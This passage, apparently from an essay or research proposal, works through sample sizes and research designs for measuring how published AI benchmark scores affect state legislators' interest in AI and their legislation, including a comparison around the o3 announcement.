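offices. Detecting a rise from 10 to 13 percent would take about 1,770 offices for each version, or 7,080 in all, just within the number that received emails in the original experiment. Bills are much rarer than clicks. If 2 percent of legislators would normally sponsor an AI bill and a score raised this to 2.6 percent, each version would have to go to about 9,800 offices, more than all the state legislatures have. The experiment could therefore measure interest but probably not legislation. For something in between, researchers could follow the legislators' speeches for a year and have people who did not know which email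 each office had received sort the mentions of AI into capability and risk.

Such an experiment could not measure the effect that GPT-4's scores had in 2023, because legislators have since had years to form their own opinions of AI. To study past effects, researchers could compare announcements that separated scores from public access. ChatGPT became publicly available without famous scores, while OpenAI published impressive results for o3 in December 2024, months before it released the model. Daily counts of mentions in legislatures after the o3 announcement would come closer to showing the effect of scores alone. The period is short, though, because DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and many legislators were on their Christmas break for part of that month.
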